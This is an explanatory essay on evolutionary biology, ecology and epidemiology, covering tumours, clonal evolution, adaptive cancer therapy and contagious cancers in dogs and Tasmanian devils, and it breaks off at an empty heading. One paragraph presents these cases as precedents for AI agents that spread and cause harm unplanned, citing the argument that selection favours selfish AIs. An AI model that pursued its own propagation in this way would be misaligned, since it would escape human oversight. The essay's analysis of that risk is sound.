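# Cancers, invasive species and computer worms as precedents for unplanned runaway replicators

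## How things without foresight come to dominate by being copied

A runaway replicator is something whose copies produce further copies, in numbers that nobody intended and that existing restraints fail to check. One example is a tumour, a line of the body's own cells that keeps dividing when it should stop. Others are cane toads in Australia and the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer in 1988. None of them has foresight, the ability to choose an action because of its predicted consequences. A few ideas from evolutionary biology, ecology and epidemiology explain how they spread without it.

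### What counts as a replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes. Taken literally, this definition is slightly too broad, because a replicator spreads only if its copies are copied in turn. Two copies of a receipt left in a drawer, for example, do not spread. Dawkins also denied that a whole animal is a replicator, because sexual reproduction breaks up its genetic make-up in every generation. That restriction matters little for tracing how something spreads, and in the wider sense toads, tumour cells and computer files are all replicators. The descendants of a single replicator form a lineage, or clone.

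The definition of a replicator doesn't require it to do its own copying. A photocopier does the copying for a page, and an enzyme did it for one of the simplest replicators studied. In the late 1960s Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus called Qβ in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of chemical building blocks, then kept moving small samples into fresh tubes. After 74 transfers, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA had lost all three of its genes and kept the stretch that the enzyme recognises. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 units to 218, and *Protein engineering* reports a fifteenfold increase in copying speed. Copying errors had produced some shorter strands, which took less time to copy, so each new tube started with more of them.

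Fitness here means the average number of copies a variant leaves that can themselves be copied, not the variant's quality. The 218-unit strand could not function as a virus because it had lost the genes a virus needs, but in a tube where the enzyme was supplied, those genes would have been a burden with no benefit.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The molecules in Spiegelman's tubes met three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew from Darwin's argument. The conditions in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) are that individuals in a population differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

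Lewontin argued that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. They don't need to have genes or even be alive, and they don't need to compete for anything scarce. His example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share rises, even though it takes nothing from the other.

The outcome changes if the same broth lacks one of the conditions. If it contains only one strain, with no variation, the bacteria multiply but the makeup of the population stays the same. If some cells divide faster than others but daughters don't inherit their mothers' speed, the fast cells still leave more daughters, but those daughters are fast or slow in the same proportions as before, so the mix doesn't change from one generation to the next. If the strains differ only in something that doesn't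 affect division, such as colour, their shares change only by chance, which biologists call drift.

Reproduction matters too. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes a population in which disease kills one type faster than another while none of its members reproduce. He calls this culling and treats it as only part of natural selection. The survivors are hardier, but no further improvement can build on that until they reproduce.

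The three conditions are a good but imperfect recipe, and two of Godfrey-Smith's counterexamples show where it needs care. In the first, every individual of types A and B leaves exactly two offspring, but A does so after one day and B after two. Their fitness is equal if measured by number of offspring. Yet A doubles every day while B doubles every two days, so after ten days the ratio of A to B has risen 32-fold. Fitness therefore has to include the speed of reproduction whenever generations differ in length.

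In the other example there are three short individuals and three tall ones. Each short one leaves one short offspring. Two of the tall ones leave one tall offspring each, and the third leaves seven, of which four are tall and three short. On average, tall parents have more offspring than short parents, and their offspring are taller, so all three conditions appear to hold for height. But the next generation has six short members and six tall, the same proportions as before. The proportions stayed the same because the tall parent with the most offspring was also the one that passed on its height least reliably. Anyone applying the conditions to a real case should therefore check whether the individuals that leave the most copies are the ones that pass on the trait.

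Inheritance can otherwise be fairly imprecise, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble random individuals. The conditions can also hold when a breeder decides which animals mate. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection, so his account can also apply when people do the copying.

### Growth, and what stops it

Selection concerns shares of a population. For sheer numbers, ecologists start from the exponential equation dN/dt = rN, where N is the size of the population, t is time and r is the growth rate per individual. Every newcomer adds to the growth, so with r at 0.1 a year the population doubles about every seven years for as long as r holds. In practice something gets in the way, and the logistic equation adds a brake:

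dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available hosts, food or machines can support. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At N = K the bracket is zero and growth stops, and above K the population shrinks. With r at 0.1 and K at 1,000, a population of 100 gains 9 individuals per unit of time, one of 500 gains 25, and one of 900 gains 9.

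*Wildebeest in the Serengeti* (Stratton 2012) applies this to a real herd. Rinderpest, a cattle virus related to measles, reached East Africa in 1889 and cut the Serengeti's wildebeest from over a million to about 200,000 by 1900. Further outbreaks kept the population at that level for half a century. The Kenyan government then vaccinated domestic cattle, and by 1963 the disease had effectively disappeared. The wildebeest, which had not been vaccinated themselves, increased sixfold and levelled off at around 1.2 million in about 1975 (*Long-term surveys of age structure in 13 ungulate and one ostrich species* gives 1977). Their average growth rate was roughly 12% a year. Another sixty years of growth at that rate would have produced more than a billion wildebeest.

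*A Disease-Mediated Trophic Cascade in the Serengeti* describes the change as a shift from control by disease to limitation by resources. More grazing also led to less fire, which led to more trees. The logistic curve fits the herd's size only loosely, because the food supply, and so the number of animals the plains can feed, varies with rainfall. The herd rose above the curve in the wet years of the 1970s and fell below a million after a severe drought in 1994.

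Epidemiologists describe the same kind of process with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases each case causes. An outbreak is expected to grow if R is above 1 and to die out if it is below. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to demography, where it was a count of offspring. The paper distinguishes the basic number, R0, which assumes that everyone is susceptible, from the effective R, which falls as immunity spreads. If a measles case would infect 15 people in a population with no immunity, it would infect an average of one where 14 out of every 15 people are immune.

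How fast an infection spreads depends on both R and how long each round of infection takes. If R is 2 and a round takes a day, a single case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round, ten days later. If a round takes a month, reaching that number takes ten months.

R also depends on the population a germ spreads in, not just on the germ. Delamater and colleagues cite a review in which feasible values of R0 for measles ranged from 3.7 to 203.3, depending on how people lived and mixed. *The Basic Reproduction Number* splits R0 into three factors: the chance of infection per contact, the number of contacts per unit of time, and how long an infection lasts. With a 10% chance of infection per contact, five contacts a day and an infection lasting six days, R0 is 3. Halving the contacts lowers it to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. Halving the duration as well lowers it to 0.75, and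 the outbreak fades without any change to the germ. The same measure applies to a herd at its carrying capacity, where R is 1 because each animal leaves, on average, one that survives to replace it.

### What a 5% advantage does

Suppose a variant leaves 5% more copies per generation than its rival, and starts at one copy for every million of the rival's. If the rival multiplies by some factor w each generation, the variant multiplies by 1.05w. The w cancels when one divides the two, so the ratio of variant to rival grows by 1.05 every generation, whatever w happens to be. Parity comes when 1.05 multiplied by itself t times equals a million:

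t = ln 10⁶ / ln 1.05 ≈ 13.82 / 0.0488 ≈ 283 generations

For about 189 generations, the variant makes up less than 1% of the population. It then grows from 1% to half in 94 generations, and from half to 99% in another 94. Someone sampling the population at random would have little reason for alarm during the first two thirds of the time the variant takes to reach half.

The time this takes depends on how long a generation lasts. 283 generations take under four days if each lasts twenty minutes, and about 7,000 years if each lasts twenty-five years. A larger advantage reduces the number of generations needed, to only 34 for an advantage of 50%. Lewontin applies the same arithmetic to evening primrose pollen, where one type fertilises 2.7 times as successfully as the other and the losing gene becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

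This calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant. In some populations a type does well only while it is rare, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes how two such types can each settle at half the population and stay there. A variant that starts as a single copy can also disappear by chance before its 5% advantage has any effect.

### Growth is not selection

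Because w cancels, the variant's rise does not depend on whether the population as a whole is growing. If the rival leaves 0.80 copies per generation and the variant leaves 0.84, both are dying out, but the variant's share still rises on the same schedule.

A population can also grow without evolving. The basic logistic equation assumes that all individuals are identical, so the population it describes can multiply a thousandfold without changing in composition. The wildebeest surely differed from one another, but a virus had stopped killing their calves, which is enough to explain their sixfold increase without any change in the animals. A computer worm can likewise fill a network without evolving if every copy is the same program.

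Copying without change and copying with inherited variation call for different responses, though people confuse them because both produce many more copies. If a replicator spreads without changing, whatever stops the first copy will also stop later ones. If its copies vary and pass on their differences, the remedy itself can favor copies that resist it. In Lewontin's account, one of Spiegelman's mutant RNAs and the ordinary strain both doubled every minute until the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying. The mutant then doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strain every 4.1. Over an hour, that difference would multiply the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA by about 40,000.

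### Five questions for each case

People compare AI agents (language models connected to tools and memory so that they can act over many steps) to cancers, invasive species and computer worms because the agents that get copied most might cause harm without any system planning it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would favour selfish agents in this way, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. How far these comparisons can inform that worry depends on the details of each case, which five questions help to identify.

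- What is copied, and what does the copying? A bacterium divides by itself. Spiegelman's RNA needed an enzyme and somebody with a pipette, and without them it would have sat in the tube.
- What varies, and do the copies inherit it? If the answer is nothing, the case is one of growth only, however spectacular.
- Which restraint failed? For the wildebeest it was a disease. Often the replicator itself is nothing new, and the change lies in its surroundings.
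- What does it live on? The supply of food, hosts or machines sets the carrying capacity, and so how large the thing could have become if left alone.
- What ended the growth? A population may run out of food, or somebody may put a restraint back, or an accident may intervene. Only a deliberate remedy is something people can plan to use again.

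## Tumours: cells that escape the body's controls

The lining of the oesophagus, the tube between the throat and the stomach, renews itself throughout life. Cells divide in its bottom layer, and some of their daughters stop dividing, move up to the surface and fall off. On average, a dividing cell leaves one daughter that will divide again, so R is 1 and the lining keeps its thickness. A mutation that raised that average even slightly would start exponential growth if nothing else stopped it.

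Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection hold among the cells of every animal that replaces its cells. Copying errors make the cells differ, daughter cells inherit the errors, and some errors affect how often a cell divides or how long it lives. Most people still go for decades without a dangerous tumour because their bodies restrain cells in several ways at once.

### How a body restrains its cells

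The body's most direct restraint on its cells is to limit their division. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes redundant checks on the cell cycle, backed up by mechanisms that act when a cell starts to divide when it shouldn't. Such a cell may enter senescence, a lasting halt to division, or apoptosis, an orderly self-destruction that also removes infected and malformed cells.

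DNA repair corrects damage before daughter cells inherit it. Telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, limit how many times a cell lineage can divide. They shorten with division unless something rebuilds them, and cells whose telomeres have become too short stop dividing. *The Cheating Cell* (Reese, 2020) lists escape from this limit, called "replicative immortality", among six capabilities of cancer cells that the biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg identified in 2000. Immune cells also kill some abnormal cells.

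The layout of a tissue also affects how quickly its cells evolve. The intestine is lined with small pits called crypts, each with a few long-lived stem cells at the bottom. A mutant stem cell may take over its own crypt but spread no further. Aktipis and colleagues point out that if whole crypts compete instead of single cells, the competing population is several orders of magnitude smaller and its generations are longer, which slows evolution inside the body.

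These restraints act on different parts of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Repair reduces variation, while the checks on division and the triggers for cell death take away the advantage of a fast-dividing mutant. Shedding removes most mutations along with the cells that carry them. A lineage that has lost one restraint is still subject to the others, which is why biologists describe cancer as a sequence of steps.

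### One cell's descendants

The standard account of that sequence comes from the pathologist Peter Nowell's *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (1976). In his account, a tumour begins when a change in a single normal cell gives it a growth advantage over its neighbours. The cell's descendants multiply, and because they are genetically unstable, they keep producing mutants. Nearly all the mutants die, from a faulty metabolism or an immune attack. Occasionally one has a further advantage, and its descendants become the new majority until a still more successful mutant's descendants replace them.

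Part of the evidence that tumours have a single founder cell came from women with two versions of an enzyme whose gene is on the X chromosome. Each cell in a woman's body uses only one of her two X chromosomes, so a patch of normal tissue in these women contains some cells that make one version and some that make the other. Their tumours typically contained only one kind of cell, as they would if all the cells came from one ancestor.

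For the later steps, Nowell relied on changes in chromosomes, the only genetic changes that were easy to see at the time. As the cells in some virus-induced rat tumours gained an extra chromosome 7, then a 13, then a 12, they lost their specialised features. In one human leukaemia, 85 to 90% of typical cases share the same abnormal chromosome, and the disease often worsens when a subpopulation of cells with additional changes takes over. Nowell conceded that such correlations do not prove cause. Most studies had also examined each tumour only once, so researchers had to infer the rest of its history.

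The instability he describes is what distinguishes a tumour from Spiegelman's RNA. The RNA's rate of copying errors depended on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied. In a tumour, a mutation can damage the machinery that keeps mutations rare, so every later division is more likely to produce a new variant. People with the inherited disease xeroderma pigmentosum are born with one such fault, in DNA repair, and develop multiple skin cancers.

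### Why cancer becomes so much commoner with age

Two decades before Nowell, Peter Armitage and Richard Doll inferred from death records alone that cancer develops in a sequence of steps. Earlier researchers had noticed that cancer deaths among adults rise with roughly the sixth power of age. In *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, Armitage and Doll (1954) asked whether this would follow if a cell had to undergo about seven changes in a fixed order.

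The reasoning is short. If a particular change is rare and strikes at a constant rate p per year, the chance that a given cell has undergone it by age t is about pt. For a cancer that needs k changes to appear at age t, the first k − 1 must already have happened, which contributes a factor of t for each. The last must happen at that moment, so it contributes only its rate. Because the changes have to come in one particular order, one divides by the number of possible orders of the first k − 1:

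I(t) ≈ N · p₁p₂…pₖ · tᵏ⁻¹ / (k − 1)!

I(t) is the rate of new cancers at age t, and N is the number of cells at risk. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the same formula. With seven stages, doubling the age multiplies the rate by 2⁶, or 64, so a 70-year-old would have 64 times the risk of a 35-year-old. Ageing from 60 to 66 raises the rate by about 77%. Halving the rate of any one change halves I(t) at every age.

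Armitage and Doll tested this on deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951, between the ages of 25 and 74. For cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the best-fitting power of age was between 4.97 and 6.48. Cancers of the lung, breast, prostate and several other organs did not follow a power law. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes that vary over a lifetime or between generations, such as hormones and smoking. The explanation is plausible for each of these organs, but the model could fit almost any curve if the causes were free enough to vary.

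They did not assume that the changes were mutations. They also noted that strokes and stomach ulcers become more common with age in a similar way, though they found it hard to believe that those had seven stages too. Fewer stages would be enough if one of the rates increased with age, and in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (1957) they proposed a theory with two. The law also fails in old age. *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a 2026 paper on a nerve disease to which others had applied the model, points out that the law was only an approximation for younger adults and cannot hold where incidence stops accelerating.

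Nowell's account suggests one reason why it is so hard to infer the number of stages from the curve. A mutation that occurs in one division in a million will almost certainly not occur when any particular cell divides. But if an earlier change has already produced a clone of a million cells, about one of them will acquire the new mutation each time the clone divides. Growth after one step therefore shortens the wait for the next, and the simple formula leaves this out. Only the multistage model's broader claim still holds, namely that several rare failures have to accumulate in the same lineage, which takes decades.

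### Cancer as cheating

According to Aktipis and colleagues, a multicellular body depends on five kinds of cooperation among its cells, and cancer is cheating on that cooperation. By cheating they mean breaking a shared rule in a way that raises the cell's own fitness, and they explicitly do not mean that the cell has a strategy.

| Form of cooperation | In a healthy body | In a cancer |
|---|---|---|
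| Limits on proliferation | Most cells divide only when the tissue needs them | Cells divide without control |
| Controlled cell death | Damaged and surplus cells die | Such cells survive |
| Division of labour | Cells specialise | Cells fail to specialise and form disorganised masses |
| Sharing of resources | Vessels distribute food and oxygen | Cells draw in new blood vessels and take more than their share |
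| Upkeep of the surroundings | Cells maintain the material around them, and waste gets cleared | Cells break that material down and invade |

*Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025), by three of the original team and a new colleague, adds staying close together as a sixth kind of cooperation. Cells break this rule in metastasis, when they leave their tissue and settle elsewhere in the body. The paper also reports that cancer cells can start cooperating with one another again. Clusters that detach and travel together appear to be better at forming new tumours than we would expect from the same account if the cells were purely cheats.

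The 2015 survey found cancers or cancer-like growths in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae. Disorganised or unspecialised cells turned up in every branch that had such growths. Part of that result follows from the method, because the survey inferred from a growth's appearance that cells had broken the limits on division or death. The differences between branches are more informative. Metastasis seems almost confined to animals, whose cells can move and are carried by blood vessels. Rigid walls hold a plant's cells in place, so a plant tumour usually stays where it started and is less often lethal.

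### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

If each step towards cancer gives a cell an advantage, healthy tissue should contain clones that have taken one or two steps. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues looked for such clones in nine organ donors aged 20 to 75 with no known oesophageal disease (*Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, 2018). They cut the lining into 844 squares of 2 mm² each and sequenced 74 cancer genes in every one.

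To separate selection from chance, the researchers compared mutations that alter a gene's protein with synonymous mutations, which do not. Without selection, both kinds should appear in detectable clones at the rates that the mutation process predicts. In 14 genes, protein-altering mutations were far more common than predicted. Mutations that cut short the protein of a gene called NOTCH1 were more than 50 times as frequent as expected, so cells with a broken NOTCH1 had outgrown their neighbours.

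Mutant clones occupied a surprisingly large share of the lining, even though the tissue looked normal under a microscope. In middle-aged and elderly donors, cells with NOTCH1 mutations made up 12 to 80% of the lining, and cells with mutations in TP53, a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from dividing, made up 2 to 37%. Each square centimetre held tens to hundreds of selected clones. With only nine donors, the study was too small to show how these figures vary with smoking or ancestry. The share was lower in the stomach, where *The somatic mutation landscape of normal gastric epithelium*, a 2025 study, put it at roughly 8% of the lining by the age of 60. The stomach's lining consists of separate glands, which may confine the clones, although that study's figures alone do not establish this.

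Most of these winning clones never become cancers. About 9,200 people a year are diagnosed with oesophageal cancer in the United Kingdom, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute, while tens of millions of adults there must carry such clones if the donors were at all typical. Mutations in NOTCH1 may even make a clone less likely to become cancerous. Only about 10% of the relevant oesophageal cancers have one, a share several times lower than in the healthy lining around them, whereas over 90% have a mutation in TP53. The later paper *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium but impair tumor growth* (Abby, Dentro and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in mice.

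The clones stop growing because they run out of room. *Simulations reveal that different responses to cell crowding* (Kostiou, Hall and colleagues, 2021) reports that mouse skin clones with mutations in p53, the counterpart of human TP53, grow approximately along the logistic curve. In an experiment described in *Cell competition*, mutant cells with blocked Notch signalling replaced the entire lining of the mouse oesophagus. The cells became about 30% more crowded, and then the balance between dividing and departing daughter cells returned, bringing R, which had risen above 1, back to 1. A year or more later the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours.

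In *Precancer*, Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021) found that such clones can also destroy tumours. They gave mice drinking water containing a mutation-causing chemical found in tobacco smoke. Ten days after the treatment ended, each oesophagus contained hundreds of microscopic tumours, some with only about 20 cells. A year after treatment, about one was left. The tumours' cells had divided normally and had not self-destructed at an unusual rate, so the missing tumours had not died from within. Mice without a working immune system lost their tumours just as fast, so the immune system was not responsible either.

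The remaining explanation was competition with the surrounding mutant clones. When the team switched on a highly competitive mutation in the normal lining, tumours disappeared faster, and the rate rose as the new clones spread. When they gave the mice a drug that removed the clones' advantage, more tumours survived. Over 98% of the tumours that lasted a year carried mutations in Notch1 or one other gene, so the survivors were apparently those that could match their neighbours. Because tumour survival changed in both experiments as expected, this is strong evidence that competition removes tumours in mice. Nobody has shown that it happens in people, though Colom and colleagues found similar tiny growths in healthy human tissue.

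Spreading fast and doing harm are thus separate properties. In the oesophagus, the mutant clones that spread most successfully are mostly harmless, and they compete for space with the dangerous ones. This competition protects only partially, because cancers also start in mutant clones. *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis* reports that p53 mutants promote cancer at several stages and that competition from other clones holds them back.

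### Whales, elephants and the evolution of restraint

Whales and elephants get much less cancer than their size predicts, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. A whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives about as long. If each of its cells were as likely as a human cell to start a cancer, almost every whale would get cancer, since far more than one person in a thousand does.

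A common hypothesis, according to Aktipis and colleagues, is that large animals have evolved more restraints. Elephants appear to have many copies of TP53, whereas humans inherit one from each parent. If a mutation breaks one copy, an elephant's cell has spares. Naked mole rats, which live long for their size, also seem well protected. More than 380 post-mortem examinations of laboratory animals found early growths but no malignant tumours.

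On this view, natural selection among animals, not among cells, produced the body's restraints. Animals whose cells escaped control before they could breed left no offspring, while their relatives with tighter control did. This selection takes many generations and many deaths, and it has had hundreds of millions of years to work. It protects animals mainly until they have bred, which fits the steep rise of human cancer later in life. The elephant's extra genes are suggestive, but a single species cannot show how much of the paradox they explain.

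### Drug resistance

Treatment adds a new restraint, and tumours often escape it in the same way as the old ones. The idea that resistant cells exist before the drug arrives goes back to an experiment on bacteria. *Therapy's Shadow*, a history of the subject, recounts how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943 that bacteria resistant to a virus arise by mutation whether or not they have met the virus. Cancer doctors of the 1960s concluded that they had to kill every tumour cell, since any resistant survivor could regrow the tumour.

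Where a cure is out of reach, maximum doses may make matters worse. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, describe the mechanism with an extended logistic equation. Leaving out a scaling factor, the number of resistant cells R changes as

dR/dt = rR(1 − (R + aS)/K)

where S is the number of drug-sensitive cells and a (their α) measures how much one sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones, compared with one more resistant cell. (R in this equation is a count of cells, not the reproduction number.) Take K = 10,000, a = 2 and 100 resistant cells. With 4,000 sensitive cells present, the bracket is 0.19. If the drug kills all of them, it rises to 0.99 and the resistant cells multiply five times as fast. With 5,000 sensitive cells the bracket is slightly negative, and the resistant cells dwindle. Everything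 depends on a being large, which it will be if resistance costs a cell something when no drug is around.

The trial based on this enrolled men whose prostate cancer had spread and kept growing despite hormone treatment. The drug, abiraterone, cuts off the tumour's own supply of testosterone. For the 17 men on adaptive therapy, doctors stopped the drug once PSA, a blood protein that tracks the amount of tumour, had fallen below half its starting level. They resumed the drug when PSA returned to its starting level, and repeated the cycle. A comparison group of 16 men took abiraterone continuously.

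The median time until scans showed the cancer progressing was 33.5 months with adaptive therapy and 14.3 months in the comparison group. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy, compared with 31.3 months. By the time of the report, all 16 men in the comparison group had died, while seven in the adaptive group were alive and four of them were still cycling on and off the drug after 53 to 70 months. The adaptive group was off the drug for 46% of its time on the trial.

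The comparison is the weak point because nobody assigned patients at random. The researchers found the 16 men in the same hospital's records. These men had met the entry criteria but chosen standard dosing, and men who choose a trial may differ from those who don't in ways that PSA levels don't show. Trial patients also had more frequent blood tests. If a scan showed growth during a drug-free spell, a trial patient went back on the drug and could return to cycling, an option that continuous treatment does not offer. Time to progression may therefore measure slightly different things in the two groups.

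Comparing survival avoids that last problem, but the numbers are small. The death rate in the adaptive group was 0.41 times that in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.83. That interval corresponds to a p-value of around 0.01, which is weaker evidence than the p < 0.001 printed next to it.

Larger randomised trials of a similar idea, switching hormone treatment on and off on a schedule, found little or no benefit, according to the 2025 review *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*. Zhang and colleagues reply that those trials began with eight months of continuous treatment, which their own simulations suggest would have killed nearly all the sensitive cells the method needs. The principle is ecologically sound and the results are encouraging, but only a randomised trial can show how much of the 27 extra months of survival came from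 the schedule.

### How much of this is natural selection?

Some researchers doubt that selection explains much of a tumour's growth once it is under way. Williams and colleagues (2016) devised a test for neutral evolution, in which all the tumour's cells are equally fit. A mutation that arises when a neutral tumour has 100 cells ends up in about 1% of its final cells, and one that arises at 1,000 cells ends up in about 0.1%. By the time the tumour has ten times as many cells, it has had about ten times as many new mutations. The number of mutations carried by at least a fraction f of the cells should therefore rise in proportion to 1/f.

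*Tumour heterogeneity and evolutionary dynamics in colorectal cancer* reports that about a third of cancers fitted this pattern. The analysis covered 904 cases of 14 types, according to *Understanding Intratumor Heterogeneity and Evolution in NSCLC*. *Punctuated evolution of canonical genomic aberrations in uveal melanoma* reports that all 12 samples of uveal melanoma, an eye cancer, fitted the pattern.

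A good fit to a neutral model is weaker evidence of neutral evolution than it appears. Bozic and colleagues answered that an advantageous mutation spends little time at the intermediate frequencies that sequencing can detect. The rest of the time it is either too rare to detect or already in nearly every cell, and in both cases the remaining mutations look neutral. In normal skin, for example, the sizes of mutant clones fit neutral drift well, yet the same data contain an excess of protein-altering mutations, which points to strong selection. Hall, Jones and Hall (2019) showed in *Relating evolutionary selection and mutant clonal dynamics in normal epithelia* that clone sizes cannot rule out selection when limited space and competition between neighbouring cells are taken into account.

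The two sides are also partly describing different periods. The uveal melanoma study concluded that the few changes the cancer needs come early, after which there is little left to select. That is compatible with Nowell's account of how the tumour started. Neutrality would not make a tumour less dangerous, since a population can grow without evolving. Treatment can then bring selection back if a previously irrelevant difference between cells now determines which of them survive.

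The philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain made a different objection in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations* (2012). He granted that tumour cells meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but denied that they are a model case of it. He argued that their abilities to invade tissue or attract blood vessels come mostly from mechanisms found in healthy cells, rather than from a long build-up of small improvements like the one that produced the eye. This seems right about the origin of those abilities. Wounds attract blood vessels and cells in an embryo migrate, so a tumour cell already has the genes for both. But a lineage only has to lose restraints to become a runaway, and a single mutation can break a gene that took millions of years to evolve. Selection then only has to favour the cells in which that has happened.

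### Where the growth ends

Surgery and drugs eliminate some tumours, and the competition Colom and colleagues observed in mice may eliminate many others before anyone notices them. The rest grow until they kill the body that feeds them. Selection among the cells doesn't prevent this, because a mutant that divides faster immediately becomes more common, regardless of what later happens to the host.

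Nowell wrote that a tumour can keep varying for as long as it persists. Except for the few cancers that pass between animals, a tumour lasts no longer than its host. When the patient dies, all the tumour's cells die too, and any resistance they had acquired to drugs and immune attack is lost. A tumour in anyone else has to start from a normal cell.

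## Contagious cancers: tumours that outlive their host

In a few cancers, living cells pass from one animal to another and keep dividing there, so the lineage outlives the animal it began in. The new tumour grows from these cells, not from host cells turned cancerous by a virus, so it carries the original animal's DNA. *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra*, a 2024 paper, counts 14 such lineages in the wild: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and 11 in bivalves, the group of molluscs that includes clams and mussels.

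A contagious cancer can persist long after its first host dies only if each diseased animal infects at least one other on average. R therefore has to be counted in hosts as well as in cells.

### One dog's cells, thousands of years later

Canine transmissible venereal tumour grows on the genitals of dogs and spreads when they mate. Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 546 of these tumours, collected in 43 countries between 2003 and 2016. All of them descend from the cells of a single dog. The team counted mutations that build up at a steady rate and estimated that the cancer arose about 6,200 years ago, with a plausible range of 4,100 to 8,500. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* (2016) had put the origin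 at about 11,000 years ago.

The tumours' family tree also shows where they travelled. The lineage probably arose in Central or Northern Asia and stayed there for thousands of years. It began to spread less than 2,000 years ago and reached the Americas around 500 years ago, with early colonial contact. From there, about 300 years ago, it entered Africa at least five times and returned to Europe and Asia. By a century ago it was in dog populations worldwide. Baez-Ortega and colleagues think infected dogs travelling on ships carried it. If so, the tumour could have spread across the world without becoming any better at infecting dogs.

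The mutations fit that explanation. Each tumour has on average 37,800 single-letter changes in its protein-coding DNA, more than even the most heavily mutated human cancers. As in the study of the human oesophagus, the test for selection compared mutations that alter a protein with those that don't. Across all genes, the two kinds were about as common as mutation alone would predict, so selection had mostly neither favoured the changes nor removed them. The clearest exception was in genes a cell cannot live without. Where a tumour had only one copy of such a gene, mutations that cut its protein short were a third as common as expected.

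Selection probably mattered at the start. Five genes that often drive human cancers carry mutations that may have helped this cancer grow, and all the tumours share them, so they date from before the lineage split. Baez-Ortega and colleagues found hardly any sign of selection after that. Vets have treated the disease with the drug vincristine since the 1980s, yet the team found no small mutations that had arisen repeatedly and could explain resistance to it. One likely reason for the lack of visible selection is that a new tumour grows from whichever cells happen to get across during mating, so luck can matter more than a slight advantage in growth. However, an average over thousands of genes can hide a few that selection favours, and resistance could also come from larger rearrangements of the chromosomes.

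Weak selection may even threaten the lineage. An organism that never mixes its genes with another's has trouble getting rid of slightly harmful mutations, which can build up over generations, a process called Muller's ratchet. Baez-Ortega and colleagues suggest that the dog tumour may be losing fitness in this way despite its worldwide spread. Its one known source of new genetic material is its hosts' mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy and have their own DNA. Tumour cells have taken in host mitochondria at least five times, according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity*.

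*Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, a review of contagious cancers, reports that the tumour usually shrinks by itself after three to nine months and seldom kills the dog. A living dog can mate again, which presumably helps explain how the lineage has lasted. In many Western countries the disease largely disappeared during the twentieth century because people took free-roaming dogs off the streets, which lowered R by reducing contacts between dogs.

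### The Tasmanian devil's two tumours

Tasmanian devils are carnivorous marsupials that live only on the Australian island of Tasmania. They bite one another when they mate and when they fight over carcasses, and the bites transfer cancer cells. Observers first recorded devil facial tumour disease in northeast Tasmania in 1996, but the cancer lineage, now called DFT1, had begun in a female some years earlier. *Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* (Epstein, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes the disease as almost always fatal within six months.

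Estimates of the losses depend on the method and on the assumed starting population. *Quantifying 25 years of disease-caused declines in Tasmanian devil populations* (Cunningham, Comte and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the population peaked at 53,000 in 1996, less than half of earlier estimates, and had fallen by 68% to 16,900 by 2020. Local densities fell by 82%. The loss of devils also led to more feral cats, which reduced the numbers of small native mammals such as bandicoots.

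In 2014 researchers found a second tumour, DFT2, that looks much like DFT1 but arose independently in a male. *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* (November 2025) reports that DFT1 has spread across more than 90% of Tasmania, while DFT2 still occurs only in the south. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *The devil in more detail*, report that DFT2 is slowly moving north. In laboratory dishes, DFT2 grew twice as fast as DFT1 but levelled off at a lower density. When the two shared a dish, DFT2 outcompeted DFT1 every time, even when it started with only 30% of the cells. Nobody yet knows whether it also does so in wild devils, where a tumour must also spread from one animal to the next.

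### Are the devils evolving?

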